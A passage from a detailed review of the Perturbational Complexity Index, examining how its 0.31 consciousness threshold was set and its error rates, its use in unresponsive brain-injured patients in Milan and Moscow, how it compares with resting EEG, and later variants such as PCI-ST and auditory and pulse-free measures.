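When two groups don't overlap, many thresholds can separate them. In the 2013 data, any cut-off from 0.31 to just under 0.44 divides the waking sessions from the unconscious ones. Counting the lightly sedated volunteers as conscious shrinks the range to between 0.31 and 0.34. The lowest value in that range, 0.31, matches the highest score that Casali and colleagues found in an unconscious volunteer. A cut-off halfway between the waking and unconscious groups, about 0.375, would have classed at least one ketamine dreamer and at least one lightly sedated volunteer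 as unconscious.

A low threshold errs towards calling people conscious. A waking volunteer would need to lose almost half of their usual score to be misclassified, whereas an unconscious one at the top of the range would need to gain only 0.01. This is defensible when the alternative is to overlook a conscious patient, and it is the opposite of the choice Bodien and colleagues made for their mental tasks.

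### The highest score from several sites

Casarotto and colleagues applied the threshold to each person's PCImax, the highest value from any stimulated site, rather than to an average. The choice of site hardly matters in healthy volunteers, but a low score from damaged tissue would reflect only the state of that tissue. Sinitsyn and colleagues describe stimulating several sites as a search for the best entry point. A complex response at one site shows that the brain can produce one, even if responses elsewhere are simple.

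Taking the maximum also compensates for some imperfect recordings. In the later study that introduced PCI-ST, the original index had an area under the curve of 0.995 across 382 healthy recordings scored one at a time. This is the chance that a randomly chosen recording from a conscious person scores higher than a randomly chosen one from an unconscious person, so 1 would mean no overlap. The separation becomes perfect when each person is represented by their best score, presumably because some awake volunteers had one poor recording and one or more good ones.

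Each additional stimulation site gives an unconscious person another chance to cross the threshold. Suppose an unconscious brain has a 2% chance of scoring above 0.31 at any one site. If four sites were independent, the chance of at least one score above 0.31 would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or almost 8%. Sites in the same brain are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 2%. The number of sites should therefore be about the same in the people who set the threshold and the people later tested against it, but in the 2013 recordings the midazolam and xenon volunteers received pulses at one site and the sleepers at one or two, while the protocol for brain-injured patients called for four.

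### What zero errors can show

A threshold usually performs better on the people whose data were used to choose it than on anyone else. The effect is worst when a test has many adjustable parts, and here there is only one number to adjust. The data of Sarasso and colleagues also allow a rough check. Using the highest unconscious score of 2013, 0.31, as the cut-off would have sorted all 36 of their measurements correctly, since their unconscious volunteers scored at most 0.30 and their dreamers at least 0.35. Some of the propofol volunteers may have taken part in both studies, but the xenon recordings are different, because the pulses went to different areas. The threshold has therefore held up on some new recordings, though all of them came from the group that devised the index.

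The larger problem is how few people were unconscious. Suppose that the test wrongly classes a fraction *e* of unconscious people as conscious. The chance that it classifies *n* unconscious people without a single error is

(1 − e)ⁿ

The 2013 study made no errors on the 24 volunteers who lost consciousness, but by the usual statistical standard that result is compatible with any true error rate up to about 12%. A method with a true error rate of 5% would give a perfect result on 24 people 29% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% would do so 8% of the time. Counting the 42 unconscious sessions instead of the 24 people would lower the limit to 7%, but several sessions from one person are not independent tests of the method.

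If the test made no errors in 100 unconscious people, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate would be about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take nearly 300 people. The results from the 18 non-REM sleepers in the benchmark are consistent with an error rate of up to 15% in sleepers. The argument that PCI tracks consciousness relies heavily on the six ketamine volunteers, but their results are consistent with the test missing up to 39% of ketamine dreamers.

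These are upper limits, and the most likely error rate is lower. Since 0.31 was the highest of 24 unconscious scores, a 25th unconscious person from the same population would have a one-in-25 chance of exceeding it if all orderings were equally likely, which suggests an error rate of about 4%. The mean and spread of the scores give a similar estimate. The threshold is two standard deviations above the unconscious mean of 0.23, and about 2% of values in a normal distribution lie beyond that point. For midazolam alone, the estimated error rate is higher. The mean was 0.28 and the standard deviation 0.03, so the threshold is only one standard deviation above the mean, and about one sedated person in six would exceed it. Six volunteers are too few to estimate a spread reliably, and Casali and colleagues found no significant differences between the ways of losing consciousness. But the midazolam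 group does show how a few high scores in a small sample can determine the threshold.

The lowest waking score was 0.44 in 2013 and 0.41 in 2015, and the lowest unconscious score fell from 0.12 to 0.08 over the same period. Such shifts are expected, because larger samples tend to include more extreme people. They are a reason for caution when others adopt published ranges as norms. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness*, for instance, took 0.19 to 0.31 as the range for the vegetative state and 0.32 to 0.49 for the minimally conscious state, though each range came from only six patients.

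### When the report is missing or mistaken

The error rates so far assume that the labels are right, but the labels depend on memory. A volunteer who reports no experience on waking may have had one and forgotten it. This is a serious possibility for the drugs in the benchmark, because midazolam and propofol both impair memory.

Sarasso and colleagues reply that their volunteers were healthy people with no memory problems, that each received a single drug, and that the researchers questioned them within minutes. They argue that it would be surprising if all 12 volunteers under propofol and xenon had dreamt and then forgotten. This is persuasive against the idea that everyone forgot, but less so against the idea that two or three did, and propofol can erase memories even when given alone.

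Forgetting makes a low score weaker evidence that someone is unconscious, but leaves a high score about as strong as evidence that someone is conscious. Suppose that one of the propofol volunteers with a score of 0.2 had been dreaming and forgotten it. The test would then have missed a conscious person, and its sensitivity would be less than 100%. The high scores would be unaffected, because everyone in the benchmark with a high score gave a report, at the time or afterwards.

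Conversely, if the ketamine volunteers made up their dreams while coming round, then the 2015 study found high PCI in people who had experienced nothing. Four of the six did report hallucinations as they woke. Sarasso and colleagues answer that the reports were long, emotional and structured stories, that the volunteers confirmed them an hour later, and that these four could distinguish the dream, which had nothing to do with the room, from the later stage in which the real room looked distorted. This makes wholesale invention unlikely, but the timing remains uncertain. The pulses took only a few minutes, and a report on waking doesn't show whether the dream was under way during those minutes or came later, as the drug wore off. The REM sleeper of 2013 is an easier case because dreams are so common in REM sleep.

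Deep sleep also has a labelling problem, because people can dream in non-REM sleep, as some of Nieminen and colleagues' sleepers did. The 2013 study counted its six sleepers as unconscious because of their sleep stage, so one or more of them may have been dreaming with a score below 0.28. The 2016 definition avoids this problem by counting sleepers as unconscious only if they reported no experience, but it does not by itself show how high a dreamer in deep sleep would score. The longer responses of Nieminen and colleagues' dreamers suggest a somewhat higher score than in dreamless sleep, but they don't establish whether it would be above 0.31. If a series of vivid dreamers in deep sleep scored around 0.25, that would show that PCI follows the stage of sleep more closely than it follows experience.

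There is no obvious replacement for reports, because researchers judge any other sign of consciousness, including a brain measure, by whether it agrees with what people say about themselves. But they can ask for reports sooner and more often. Waking a sleeper seconds after the last pulse leaves less time to forget than questioning someone after an hour of anaesthesia, and waking the same person repeatedly shows whether the score changes when the reports do.

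Relying on reports also limits who can take part. All 48 people with brain injuries in the benchmark are on its conscious side, and the unconscious side consists of healthy people who were asleep or had received a drug. The perfect specificity has therefore been shown only in healthy brains. An injured brain might produce a varied response to a pulse for reasons unrelated to experience, such as patches of tissue responding at different speeds, and this would not show up in the benchmark because it includes no unconscious people with brain injuries. Researchers could fill part of this gap by recording the deep sleep of people who have recovered from a stroke, then waking them and asking whether they had been experiencing anything.

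## Applying the threshold to unresponsive patients

The index was designed for patients who cannot say whether they are conscious, so researchers cannot check these patients' scores against reports, as they did with the benchmark population. They can instead compare a score with the bedside diagnosis and other brain measurements, and see whether the patient later recovers.

### The first twenty patients

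In the last part of their 2013 study, Casali and colleagues tested 20 people who had survived a coma. Twelve came from an earlier experiment by largely the same group, and eight were new. Examiners assessed each patient four times in a week with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, the standard bedside examination, whose 23 items cover hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal. Six patients showed only reflexes in all four examinations. Another six could not communicate but showed signs of awareness in at least three, including the one on the day they received the pulses. Six more had emerged from the minimally conscious state, and two were locked in. Some planned sites could not be stimulated because of gaps in the skull or surgical drains.

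| Condition | Patients | Sessions | PCI range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome | 6 | 15 | 0.19–0.31 | 0.24 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 15 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.39 |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 14 | 0.37–0.52 | 0.43 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 4 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57 |

The highest score from an anaesthetised volunteer was 0.31. No session from an unresponsive patient scored above that, and every session from the other 14 patients did. But the lowest score in the minimally conscious group was only 0.01 above the highest in the unresponsive group. Scores within each group had a standard deviation of 0.04 or 0.05, so a few more patients could easily have closed the gap. Taking each patient's highest score, as researchers did from 2016 onwards, might widen the gap a little, because the minimally conscious patient who scored 0.32 in one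 session may have scored higher in another.

Healthy, awake people can score just as close to the threshold. In *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018) recorded 20 awake volunteers whose scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.64. The lowest waking score in the 2013 study was 0.44.

All 20 patients in the 2013 study had stable diagnoses. This made them suitable for a first test, but doctors most need the measure for patients without stable diagnoses. Casali and colleagues called for a larger, independent sample.

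### Forty-three unresponsive patients

Three years later, Casarotto and colleagues applied their cut-off of 0.31 to a larger sample of 38 minimally conscious and 43 vegetative patients. Of the minimally conscious patients, 36 (94.7%) scored above the cut-off. The true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere between about 82% and 99%, but the result is far better than the 38% that mental-command tasks achieved in patients who could follow commands at the bedside.

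Nine of the 43 vegetative patients also scored above the threshold. If their diagnoses were right, these are false positives, and the test's specificity in brain-injured people is 79%. Casarotto and colleagues suggest instead that the nine may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour does not express. The scores alone cannot show which interpretation is right. A low score in an unresponsive patient fits the diagnosis, and a high score can always be interpreted as hidden consciousness, so no result in this group could show that the index had failed.

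The scores divided the vegetative patients into three subgroups, whose sizes Sinitsyn and colleagues give alongside their own:

| Subgroup | PCImax | Casarotto and colleagues, 2016 | Sinitsyn and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 0 | 13 of 43 (30%) | 0 of 11 |
| Low | Up to 0.31 | 21 of 43 (49%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| High | Above 0.31 | 9 of 43 (21%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

In the no-response subgroup, the pulse evoked no statistically significant response. Most of these patients had anoxic injuries, in which the brain has gone without oxygen, often because the heart stopped. In low-scoring patients, the response was strong at first but turned into the slow, uniform wave seen in deep sleep. In high-scoring patients, the response changed quickly and differed across the brain, as it does in people who are awake. Low and high scorers had similar total scores on the Coma Recovery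 Scale in both studies, so the bedside examination did not distinguish them.

In the 2016 study, six of the eight high scorers with known outcomes later reached a minimally conscious state. In Moscow, one of three did. Together, that is 7 of 11, or 64%. Whether this supports the index depends on how often unresponsive patients recover regardless of their score.

### When the pulse evokes nothing

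A patient with no measurable response scores 0, which is below the threshold of 0.31, so the patient counts as unconscious even though the 0 stands for a missing score. No volunteer under anaesthesia or in deep sleep scored 0, so the calibration did not include a cortex with no measurable response.

Classing these patients as low-complexity therefore assumes that the lack of response is due to the brain rather than the test, and that the untested parts of the cortex are in much the same state as the tested parts. It also assumes that a cortex too damaged to respond is too damaged to support experience.

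There are good reasons to accept this assumption for many of the patients. Lack of oxygen tends to injure the cortex widely, so a site that doesn't respond tells us more about other sites than it would after a stroke. Casarotto and colleagues stimulated about 71% of patients at three or more sites. Rosanova and colleagues report that the pulse always evoked a significant response in unresponsive patients, apart from severe anoxic cases, so poor aim probably doesn't explain most of the 13. The assumption is weaker for a patient with large lesions and only one accessible site. Magnetic pulses mainly excite cortex near the surface, so an intact region deeper in the brain could go untested.

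Excluding the vegetative patients without a measurable response raises the share who scored above the threshold from 21% to 30% (9 of 30), which is closer to the 36% in Moscow.

### The Moscow study

Sinitsyn and colleagues tested whether another hospital would get the same results with the same cut-off. They recruited 24 patients between 2 and 56 months after injury, of whom 11 were unresponsive, 12 were minimally conscious and one had emerged from the minimally conscious state. Neurologists examined each patient five times over two or three days and kept the best diagnosis. None of the patients had taken medication affecting the nervous system, including drugs for epilepsy, for at least a week before testing. This makes the scores easier to interpret but excludes many patients whom doctors would want to test.

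Eleven of the 12 minimally conscious patients (92%) scored above 0.31, and the patient who had emerged from the minimally conscious state scored 0.52. The remaining minimally conscious patient scored 0.27 and had received pulses at only one site. In Moscow, 12 of the 24 patients received pulses at one site, ten at two and two at three, because patients grew tired or restless and lesions interfered. Sinitsyn and colleagues acknowledge that some of their maximum scores may be too low as a result.

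The table of individual patients shows two separate groups, which the percentages don't show. Seven unresponsive patients scored between 0.20 and 0.26, and the other four scored between 0.45 and 0.56. Any cut-off from 0.26 to 0.44 would have sorted these 11 people in the same way. If the four high scores were chance fluctuations in low-scoring brains, they should have clustered just above the threshold. Instead they averaged 0.48, slightly more than the 0.44 of the minimally conscious patients. One of the four had the lowest total on the Coma Recovery Scale of anyone in the study. This would be expected if the patient were conscious but unable to show it, or if an injured cortex could respond in a complex way without any experience.

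The threshold matters more for the minimally conscious patients, whose scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.61 without a clear break. At a threshold of 0.40, the test would have missed five of the 12. Much of its high sensitivity therefore comes from the low threshold chosen in 2016.

The replication used new patients at a different hospital but deliberately kept the same methods. Silvia Casarotto, first author of the 2016 paper, was one of the two people who analysed the responses to the pulses, and her co-author Angela Comanducci rated the resting EEG. Both worked without knowing the diagnoses. Their involvement ensured that the numbers were comparable with those from Milan, but it also meant that the study did not test whether a team working from the published method alone would get the same values.

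### What could confirm a high score

Suppose that 150 of every 1,000 unresponsive patients are conscious and that the test detects 94% of them, or 141. Based on the benchmark data, about 4% of unconscious people might score above 0.31, though the true rate could be as high as 12%. At 4%, the test would also pick out 34 of the 850 unconscious patients, and 81% of the high scorers would be conscious. At 12%, it would pick out 102, and only 58% of the high scorers would be conscious. High scorers would make up 17.5% of all patients at the lower error rate and about 24% at the higher one. Casarotto and colleagues found high scores in 21% of patients, which is between the two, so we can't tell from their result which error rate is more accurate. The starting figure of 150 is a guess, and both error rates come from data on healthy brains.

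Researchers have most often collected evidence on later recovery. As a baseline, *Outcome Prediction of Disorders of Consciousness in the Acute Stage* reports that, of patients who are unresponsive at least a month after injury, about 50% with traumatic injuries and 85% with other injuries are still unresponsive at one year. If each of the eight high scorers in the 2016 study had a 50% chance of leaving that state, six or more would do so about 14% of the time. With a 15% chance each, this would happen about once in 4,000 times. The figure of six out of eight is therefore either unremarkable or very striking, depending largely on how the patients were injured. The chance of recovery also falls over time, so the comparison depends on when each patient was tested.

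The Moscow patient who improved did so 22 months after a traumatic injury, which is late for such a change. But she also had the highest behavioural score in the unresponsive group, and her resting EEG was the only one that was just mildly abnormal, so there were reasons besides her PCI to hope for improvement. The other two patients with high PCI and a known outcome had not improved after six months. The outcomes of all seven low scorers are unknown, so the Moscow data cannot show whether high scorers recover more often.

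Even a strong link between PCI and recovery would not show that patients with a high PCI were conscious when tested, because a high PCI might only indicate a cortex in good enough condition to recover. A patient who never improves could also be conscious throughout but unable to move or speak. Better evidence would come from a patient who recovered and could describe events from around the time of the test, as Julia Tavalaro described her years in hospital.

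Brain imaging during commands would provide more direct confirmation, because a patient who imagines playing tennis on request has understood the request. Casali and colleagues proposed testing PCI in patients who seem vegetative but whose brains respond to instructions, though neither they nor Sinitsyn and colleagues did so. Bodien and colleagues found such responses in a quarter of the patients who followed no command at the bedside, and NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of clinical research, notes that this hidden ability is associated with a greater likelihood of neurological improvement. That quarter isn't directly comparable with the 21% and 36% who had high PCI scores, because the patients Bodien and colleagues studied included some in a coma and many in a minimally conscious state. The totals also can't show whether the two methods would identify the same people.

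Comparing PCI with command-following tasks in the same patients would give lopsided evidence. A patient with a high PCI who followed commands in the scanner would clearly support the index. A high PCI in a patient who did not follow them would show little, since the tasks miss most people who can follow commands. Stronger evidence against the index would come from a patient who follows commands mentally but scores well below 0.31 at several good stimulation sites.

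A third possible check is brain metabolism. Positron emission tomography (PET) measures regional glucose use in the brain, and near-normal use in the cortex would make a high PCI more believable. Neither the 2013 study nor the Moscow one measured it. It would be weaker evidence than a response to a command. Rosanova and colleagues point out that many unresponsive patients keep large areas of active cortex that react to sights and sounds, although the reaction usually stops in the first sensory areas. Active tissue is therefore compatible with a low PCI, and a metabolic scan needs its own threshold, calibrated on patients whose consciousness has been established in another way.

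### Comparison with resting EEG

Most hospitals can record ordinary EEG cheaply and quickly, so a test that takes hours needs to provide information that EEG doesn't. Awake people with their eyes closed typically show an alpha rhythm of 8 to 13 cycles per second at the back of the head. Slow delta waves, below 4 cycles per second, dominate in deep sleep and in many unresponsive patients. A normal or only mildly abnormal recording is good evidence that a patient is conscious. An abnormal recording is harder to interpret, because alpha can also be weak in people who are dreaming, under ketamine or locked-in, and delta can be strong in some conscious people.

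Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, compared resting EEG with PCI in 39 minimally conscious patients and 39 healthy people. The patients' resting EEG varied widely, and a considerable number had strong delta and very little alpha, yet all 39 scored above the PCI threshold. Their bedside behaviour had already shown signs of awareness, so PCI agreed with the best evidence available, while resting EEG often didn't.

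The perfect score is weaker confirmation than it appears, because 28 of the 40 patients recruited had already been in the 2016 study. Two of the 38 minimally conscious patients in that study scored 0.31 or less, so presumably both were left out of the later sample, or their recordings gave higher values when analysed again.

The Moscow results allow a patient-by-patient comparison of resting EEG and PCI. Comanducci sorted the resting recordings into mildly, moderately and severely abnormal, and none was normal. Eleven minimally conscious patients had a usable recording. Two of these recordings were severely abnormal, yet the patients' PCI scores, 0.53 and 0.61, were among the highest in the study. Resting EEG detects four of the 11 if only a mild abnormality counts as a sign of consciousness, and nine if a moderate one counts too. PCI detects ten. Among the ten unresponsive patients with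 usable recordings, the looser EEG rule and PCI each flag three, though not the same three.

In the Moscow data, PCI detected consciousness in only one more patient than a lenient reading of ordinary EEG, which counts mild or moderate abnormality as evidence of consciousness. The advantage was larger in the 2016 data, where 36 of the 38 minimally conscious patients had a high PCI and 31 had a mildly or moderately abnormal EEG. Sinitsyn and colleagues describe TMS-EEG as clearly more sensitive, which is fair if only mild abnormality counts as evidence of consciousness. A doctor could begin with resting EEG and use TMS-EEG only for patients whose recordings are moderately or severely abnormal, the group for whom Sinitsyn and colleagues especially recommend it.

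### Why the values fall

In a low-scoring patient, the cortex is active and reacts to the pulse, so something must stop the reaction from developing into a complex response. Rosanova and colleagues looked for OFF-periods, which are brief silences in neuronal firing. Tononi and Massimini had suggested that these silences stop the response to a pulse from spreading in deep sleep. OFF-periods last up to a few hundred milliseconds and occur because the neurons' own firing opens potassium channels that make the cells less excitable or because inhibition from neighbouring cells is too strong.

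The researchers compared 16 unresponsive patients, all with PCI below 0.31, with 20 healthy volunteers awake and eight of those volunteers in deep sleep. Scalp electrodes cannot detect individual neurons falling silent, so the researchers relied on two signs that accompany the silence in recordings from inside the brain: a large slow wave and a drop in fast activity, above 20 cycles per second, to below its level before the pulse. Both signs appeared at every site in all 16 patients, whose eyes were open, whether or not slow waves were already present in the background. The drop in fast activity began about 103 milliseconds after the pulse in the patients and about 127 in the sleepers. It never occurred in awake volunteers.

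The silence interrupts the chain of effects that the pulse starts. While neurons are passing on the effect of the pulse, their rhythms have the same timing on every trial. After the silence, they resume at unpredictable moments, and their timing no longer depends on the pulse. Rosanova and colleagues measured how long this consistent timing, or phase-locking, lasted after a pulse to the parietal cortex. The average was 248 milliseconds in awake volunteers, 168 in sleepers and 167 in patients.

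PCI stopped growing at about 197 milliseconds in the patients and about 272 in the awake volunteers. It grew for longer in patients whose silences came later (R² = 0.46, meaning that the timing of one accounts for about 46% of the variation in the other). How long it grew was somewhat more strongly linked to when phase-locking ended (R² = 0.56). These correlations fit the idea that silences keep complexity low, but the measures come from the same recordings and partly describe the same thing. When activity stops following the pulse, fewer entries in the activation matrix pass the statistical test, so PCI can grow little further. To establish the cause, researchers would have to prevent the silences and see whether PCI rises.

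One patient nearly provided such a test without any intervention. Rosanova and colleagues recorded this patient three times over about two weeks, as the diagnosis changed from unresponsive to minimally conscious and then to emerged from the minimally conscious state. The silences weakened, phase-locking lasted longer, and PCI rose into the range of healthy waking people. However, the first recording came only 48 hours after doctors stopped sedation. Residual sedative could have produced some of the silence, and the Milan researchers avoided acute patients in their later work on resting EEG partly for this reason.

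The mechanism helps to justify using the threshold in patients. Researchers set the threshold largely with data from healthy volunteers who were asleep or under anaesthesia, and low scores have a similar physical explanation in patients and sleepers. The study offers no such support for interpreting a score of 0, because every patient in it had a measurable response, or a high score, because the researchers selected only patients below the threshold. It also did not identify what causes the silences in a given patient. Rosanova and colleagues suggest that injury could cut the fibres from the brainstem that keep the cortex awake, or reduce the connections through which cortical areas excite each other. Either injury would leave intact tissue prone to silences that a drug or electrical stimulation might in principle reverse.

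### Clinical use in 2025 and 2026

PCI remains mainly a research tool. According to Sinitsyn and colleagues, guidelines for diagnosing disorders of consciousness had by 2020 included it as a way of telling minimally conscious from unresponsive patients "to a mildly important degree". They ran the Moscow study partly in the hope of strengthening that recommendation. For that, reviewers want tests by other groups, with blinded analysts and enough data to calculate accuracy.

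The current expert review, *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, appeared in April 2026. Its dozens of contributors from many countries include Casarotto, Massimini, Rosanova and Sarasso, who helped to develop PCI, so its account of the index is not independent. The contributors offer recommendations on protocols for clinical practice and call navigation essential for patients with brain lesions. In Moscow, a test session took two and a half to three hours, including fitting the electrodes, and patients needed a brain scan first.

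Evidence that testing helps patients is missing. The studies described above compare scores with diagnoses and outcomes, and none randomly assigned patients to care guided by PCI or to ordinary care. The editors who introduced the 2013 paper wrote that prospective trials would have to assess whether the index was valid for clinical use. A trial of benefit would also have to specify what doctors do differently after a high score. Sinitsyn and colleagues suggest repeated attempts at mental-command tasks or a brain–computer interface, which would let the patient communicate through brain signals. A low score should carry less weight in decisions about care than a high one, since the test missed three of the 50 minimally conscious patients in the 2016 and Moscow studies combined.

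Commercial interests could also affect how the index reaches hospitals. Casali and colleagues declared no competing interests in 2013, when the index was new, but its developers may have acquired some since.

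## Other versions of the index and whether their numbers compare

The original test needs a brain scan, a navigated coil and hours at the bedside, which makes it impractical for most hospitals, so researchers have looked for simpler versions. Some changed the calculation. Others replaced the magnetic pulse with an electrical pulse or a sound, or scored the brain's ongoing activity without a pulse. Each version has its own scale, so the only way to relate its scores to the original threshold of 0.31 is to measure the same people with both methods.

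### Counting state transitions

Comolatti, Pigorini and colleagues (2019), in *A fast and general method to empirically estimate the complexity of brain responses*, introduced PCI-ST, which works directly on scalp voltages. The original index does poorly on these voltages because it uses a single cut-off to decide what counts as a response. Fast ripples in scalp recordings are often superimposed on a large slow wave. If the whole wave lies above the cut-off, the activation matrix has an unbroken run of ones and does not show the ripples.

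PCI-ST starts from the same average over many pulses. Principal component analysis then describes the 60 traces using as few underlying waves, called components, as possible. If every electrode recorded the same wave at a different size, one component would describe them all, but unrelated waves would each need their own. The researchers keep the strongest components, which together account for 99% of the response's strength, and discard any that barely rise above the noise.

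The next step counts the state transitions in each component. Two moments count as the same state if their voltages differ by less than a chosen tolerance. Suppose a component has voltages of 0, 5, 0, 5 and 0 at five successive moments, and the tolerance is 2. Compared with the first moment, the sequence runs same, different, same, different, same, which makes four transitions. The count is the same whichever moment is the reference. A component with a single bump (0, 5, 5, 5, 0) has only two transitions.

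Background activity goes up and down too, so the researchers make the same count on the recording from before the pulse, scale it to the same length, multiply it by 1.2 and subtract it. They try many tolerances and keep the one that leaves the largest difference, because a very small tolerance would mostly count noise. PCI-ST is the sum over all the components:

PCI-ST = Σₙ T × (Rₙ − 1.2 × Bₙ)

T is the number of time samples in the response, and Rₙ and Bₙ are the average numbers of transitions per sample in component n after and before the pulse, respectively. The sum equals the number of components multiplied by the average number of transitions in each. The number of components reflects how differently the electrodes responded, and the transitions reflect how much the response changed over time. Awake volunteers averaged 7.2 components with 6.7 transitions each, for a score of about 48.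 Unconscious volunteers averaged 4.0 components with 3.5 transitions each, for a score of about 14.

The threshold of 0.31 therefore does not apply to this scale, where even a typical unconscious person scores 14. Scores also have no upper limit, since each extra component adds to the total and a longer response can contain more transitions. Comolatti and colleagues set a new cut-off using 382 recordings from 108 healthy people, and separate cut-offs for caps with 19 and eight electrodes. Caps with fewer electrodes need their own cut-offs because they pick up less of a complex response. With eight electrodes, waking scores fell by 28% on average.

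The two indices agree well on these recordings. The area under the curve was 0.998 for PCI-ST and 0.995 for the original, and the scores correlated at 0.82. Some of that correlation must come from the wide gap between the waking and unconscious groups, so agreement within each group is probably weaker. The original took about four and a half minutes to compute per session. PCI-ST took 0.7 seconds, which in principle is fast enough for an operator to see the score while the coil is still in place.

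Results in patients were also similar. PCI-ST placed 45 of 49 minimally conscious patients above its cut-off, along with all 16 patients who had emerged from that state or were locked in. It also placed above the cut-off all nine unresponsive patients who had scored high on the original index and four of the 34 who had scored low. The share of unresponsive patients classed as potentially conscious rises from 21% to 30%, and to 35% with a standard 19-electrode cap. All three percentages come from the same recordings, and no independent evidence shows which is closest to the truth.

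The benchmark for PCI-ST includes no one who was conscious but unresponsive, such as people dreaming in REM sleep or under ketamine. All its conscious volunteers were awake, and all its unconscious ones were in non-REM sleep or under midazolam, xenon or propofol, so an index of responsiveness could have done equally well. Because PCI-ST correlates with the original index, dreamers would probably score high, but the 2019 study did not test this.

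PCI-ST also counts the transitions in a pattern each time it repeats. Voltages that alternate between 0 and 5 for 1,000 moments contain 999 transitions, whereas the Lempel-Ziv count of an alternating string stays at 3 however long the string is. Comolatti and colleagues therefore expect PCI-ST to be accurate only for short responses that die away, in which a rhythm has little time to repeat. PCI-ST needs only an averaged response, so it suits many kinds of recording, including those from rats and mice.

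### Electrical pulses inside the skull

Some people with drug-resistant epilepsy have electrodes implanted in their brains so that surgeons can find where the seizures start. Doctors can send a brief electrical pulse through one pair of electrode contacts and record the response at the others. The 2019 study included nine such patients, who received pulses at 42 sites in total, both awake and in non-REM sleep. PCI-ST was lower in sleep than when awake at every site, by 46.5% on average.

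This supports the idea that responses become simpler in sleep, but it gives no threshold. Scores varied a lot between sites in the same patient, and clinical need determined where each patient's contacts were placed. The researchers also scored the first 600 milliseconds of the response instead of 300, which tends to raise the total. A patient's score can be compared with the same patient's score in another state, but not with the scalp averages of 48 and 14.

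Comolatti, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Transcranial magnetic vs intracranial electric stimulation*, compared magnetic and electrical pulses more directly by recording the responses to both from the scalp. Twenty-two healthy volunteers received magnetic pulses, and 31 people with epilepsy received electrical ones. In waking people, the response to an electrical pulse was nearly seven times stronger (3.7 microvolts on average, against 0.55). It was also slower and came with a suppression of cortical activity. Magnetic pulses instead set off several waves of recurring activity.

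The suppression is a reason not to apply a threshold set with one kind of pulse to the other. Rosanova and colleagues treated a drop in fast activity after a magnetic pulse as a sign of OFF-periods, and found it in sleepers and unresponsive patients but never in awake volunteers. An electrical pulse can apparently produce something similar in a waking brain. PCI-ST fell from waking to non-REM sleep with both kinds of pulse, so either kind can be used to track a change of state. But the two groups differed in health as well as in the kind of pulse they received, so one set of scores can't be converted into the other.

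### Sounds in place of pulses

An auditory version of PCI needs no coil, but it loses PCI's independence from the senses because sounds reach the cortex only through the ears and auditory pathways. *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* tested 12 unresponsive patients, 12 who were minimally conscious or had emerged from that state, 24 awake volunteers and 15 sleeping ones. It first checked that each patient's inner ears responded to sound. Participants then heard noises such as rain or bubbling water, which sometimes changed partway through into a mixture of the two.

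The auditory version uses the Lempel-Ziv count and the original normalisation but makes the table of zeros and ones differently. In the original method, an entry is 1 only if the current is larger than the baseline would produce by chance, whereas the auditory version uses each electrode's average amplitude in that trial as the cut-off. The table therefore includes activity whether or not the sound caused it.

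As groups, awake volunteers and minimally conscious patients scored higher than sleepers and unresponsive patients. Among the patients, the score around the change in the sound had a correlation of 0.56 with the total on the Coma Recovery Scale. Combining the complexity scores with the size of an ordinary brain response to the start of the sound matched the bedside diagnosis in 19 of 24 patients (79%) and the latest available diagnosis, often made many months later, in 22. The original index matched the bedside diagnosis in 70 of the 81 patients in the 2016 study (86%).

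The investigators also scored a silent period after each sound. The groups still differed overall, but the scores no longer distinguished awake volunteers from unresponsive patients, so the sound accounts for only part of the difference. The investigators tested their classification rule on each of the 24 patients after fitting it to the other 23. None of the patients received magnetic pulses. An auditory score of 0.31 therefore cannot be interpreted using the original threshold.

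### Doing without a pulse

Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, asked whether ongoing EEG could replace the pulse. They used recordings of 15 volunteers from the 2015 anaesthesia study by Sarasso and colleagues, with five people each under ketamine, propofol and xenon. For each volunteer they had ongoing EEG awake and under the drug, and the highest PCI in each state. They calculated four measures:

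- Fluidity measures how much the coordination between electrodes changes. The researchers calculate how closely each of the 1,770 pairs of electrodes moves together in a short window, compare the resulting patterns across windows, and take the variance of those comparisons. It is high when the brain keeps leaving and returning to certain patterns.
- The functional repertoire is the number of different sets of electrodes that become active together in brief bursts.
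- Lempel-Ziv complexity is the same count that PCI uses, applied to the ongoing signal.
- The global activation potential is the fastest jump in overall activity.

Fluidity and PCI both separated the 20 recordings with a report of experience (15 awake, five under ketamine) from the ten without, making no errors. The functional repertoire instead separated people who had received any drug from people who had not, almost perfectly, with four of the five ketamine dreamers grouped with the drugged. PCI's accuracy on that task was only 87%, which is desirable because an index of consciousness should not detect the presence of a drug. Lempel-Ziv complexity without a pulse was less reliable. In two of the five xenon volunteers, its values awake and under the drug overlapped, and in two ketamine volunteers it was higher under the drug.

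The perfect result for fluidity is encouraging but rests on few people. Breyton and colleagues fitted the cut-off to these 30 recordings and report no test on a separate sample. By the calculation used earlier for PCI, the error rate could be up to 26% in unconscious people, given no errors in ten, and up to 45% in ketamine dreamers, given no errors in five.

A match in healthy brains may also not hold in injured ones, since many minimally conscious patients have a high PCI despite a very abnormal resting EEG. The deep-learning index in *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness* agreed less closely with PCI after brain injury, with a correlation of 0.77, than in sleep or under anaesthesia. Doctors most need a substitute for unresponsive patients, so researchers should test fluidity on them before using it in place of a pulse.

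### The click and the tap

The original method is also open to doubt because the coil clicks and stimulates nerves and muscles in the scalp, so a person may hear and feel the pulse. The EEG records the brain's response to both sensations along with the pulse's direct effect on the cortex.

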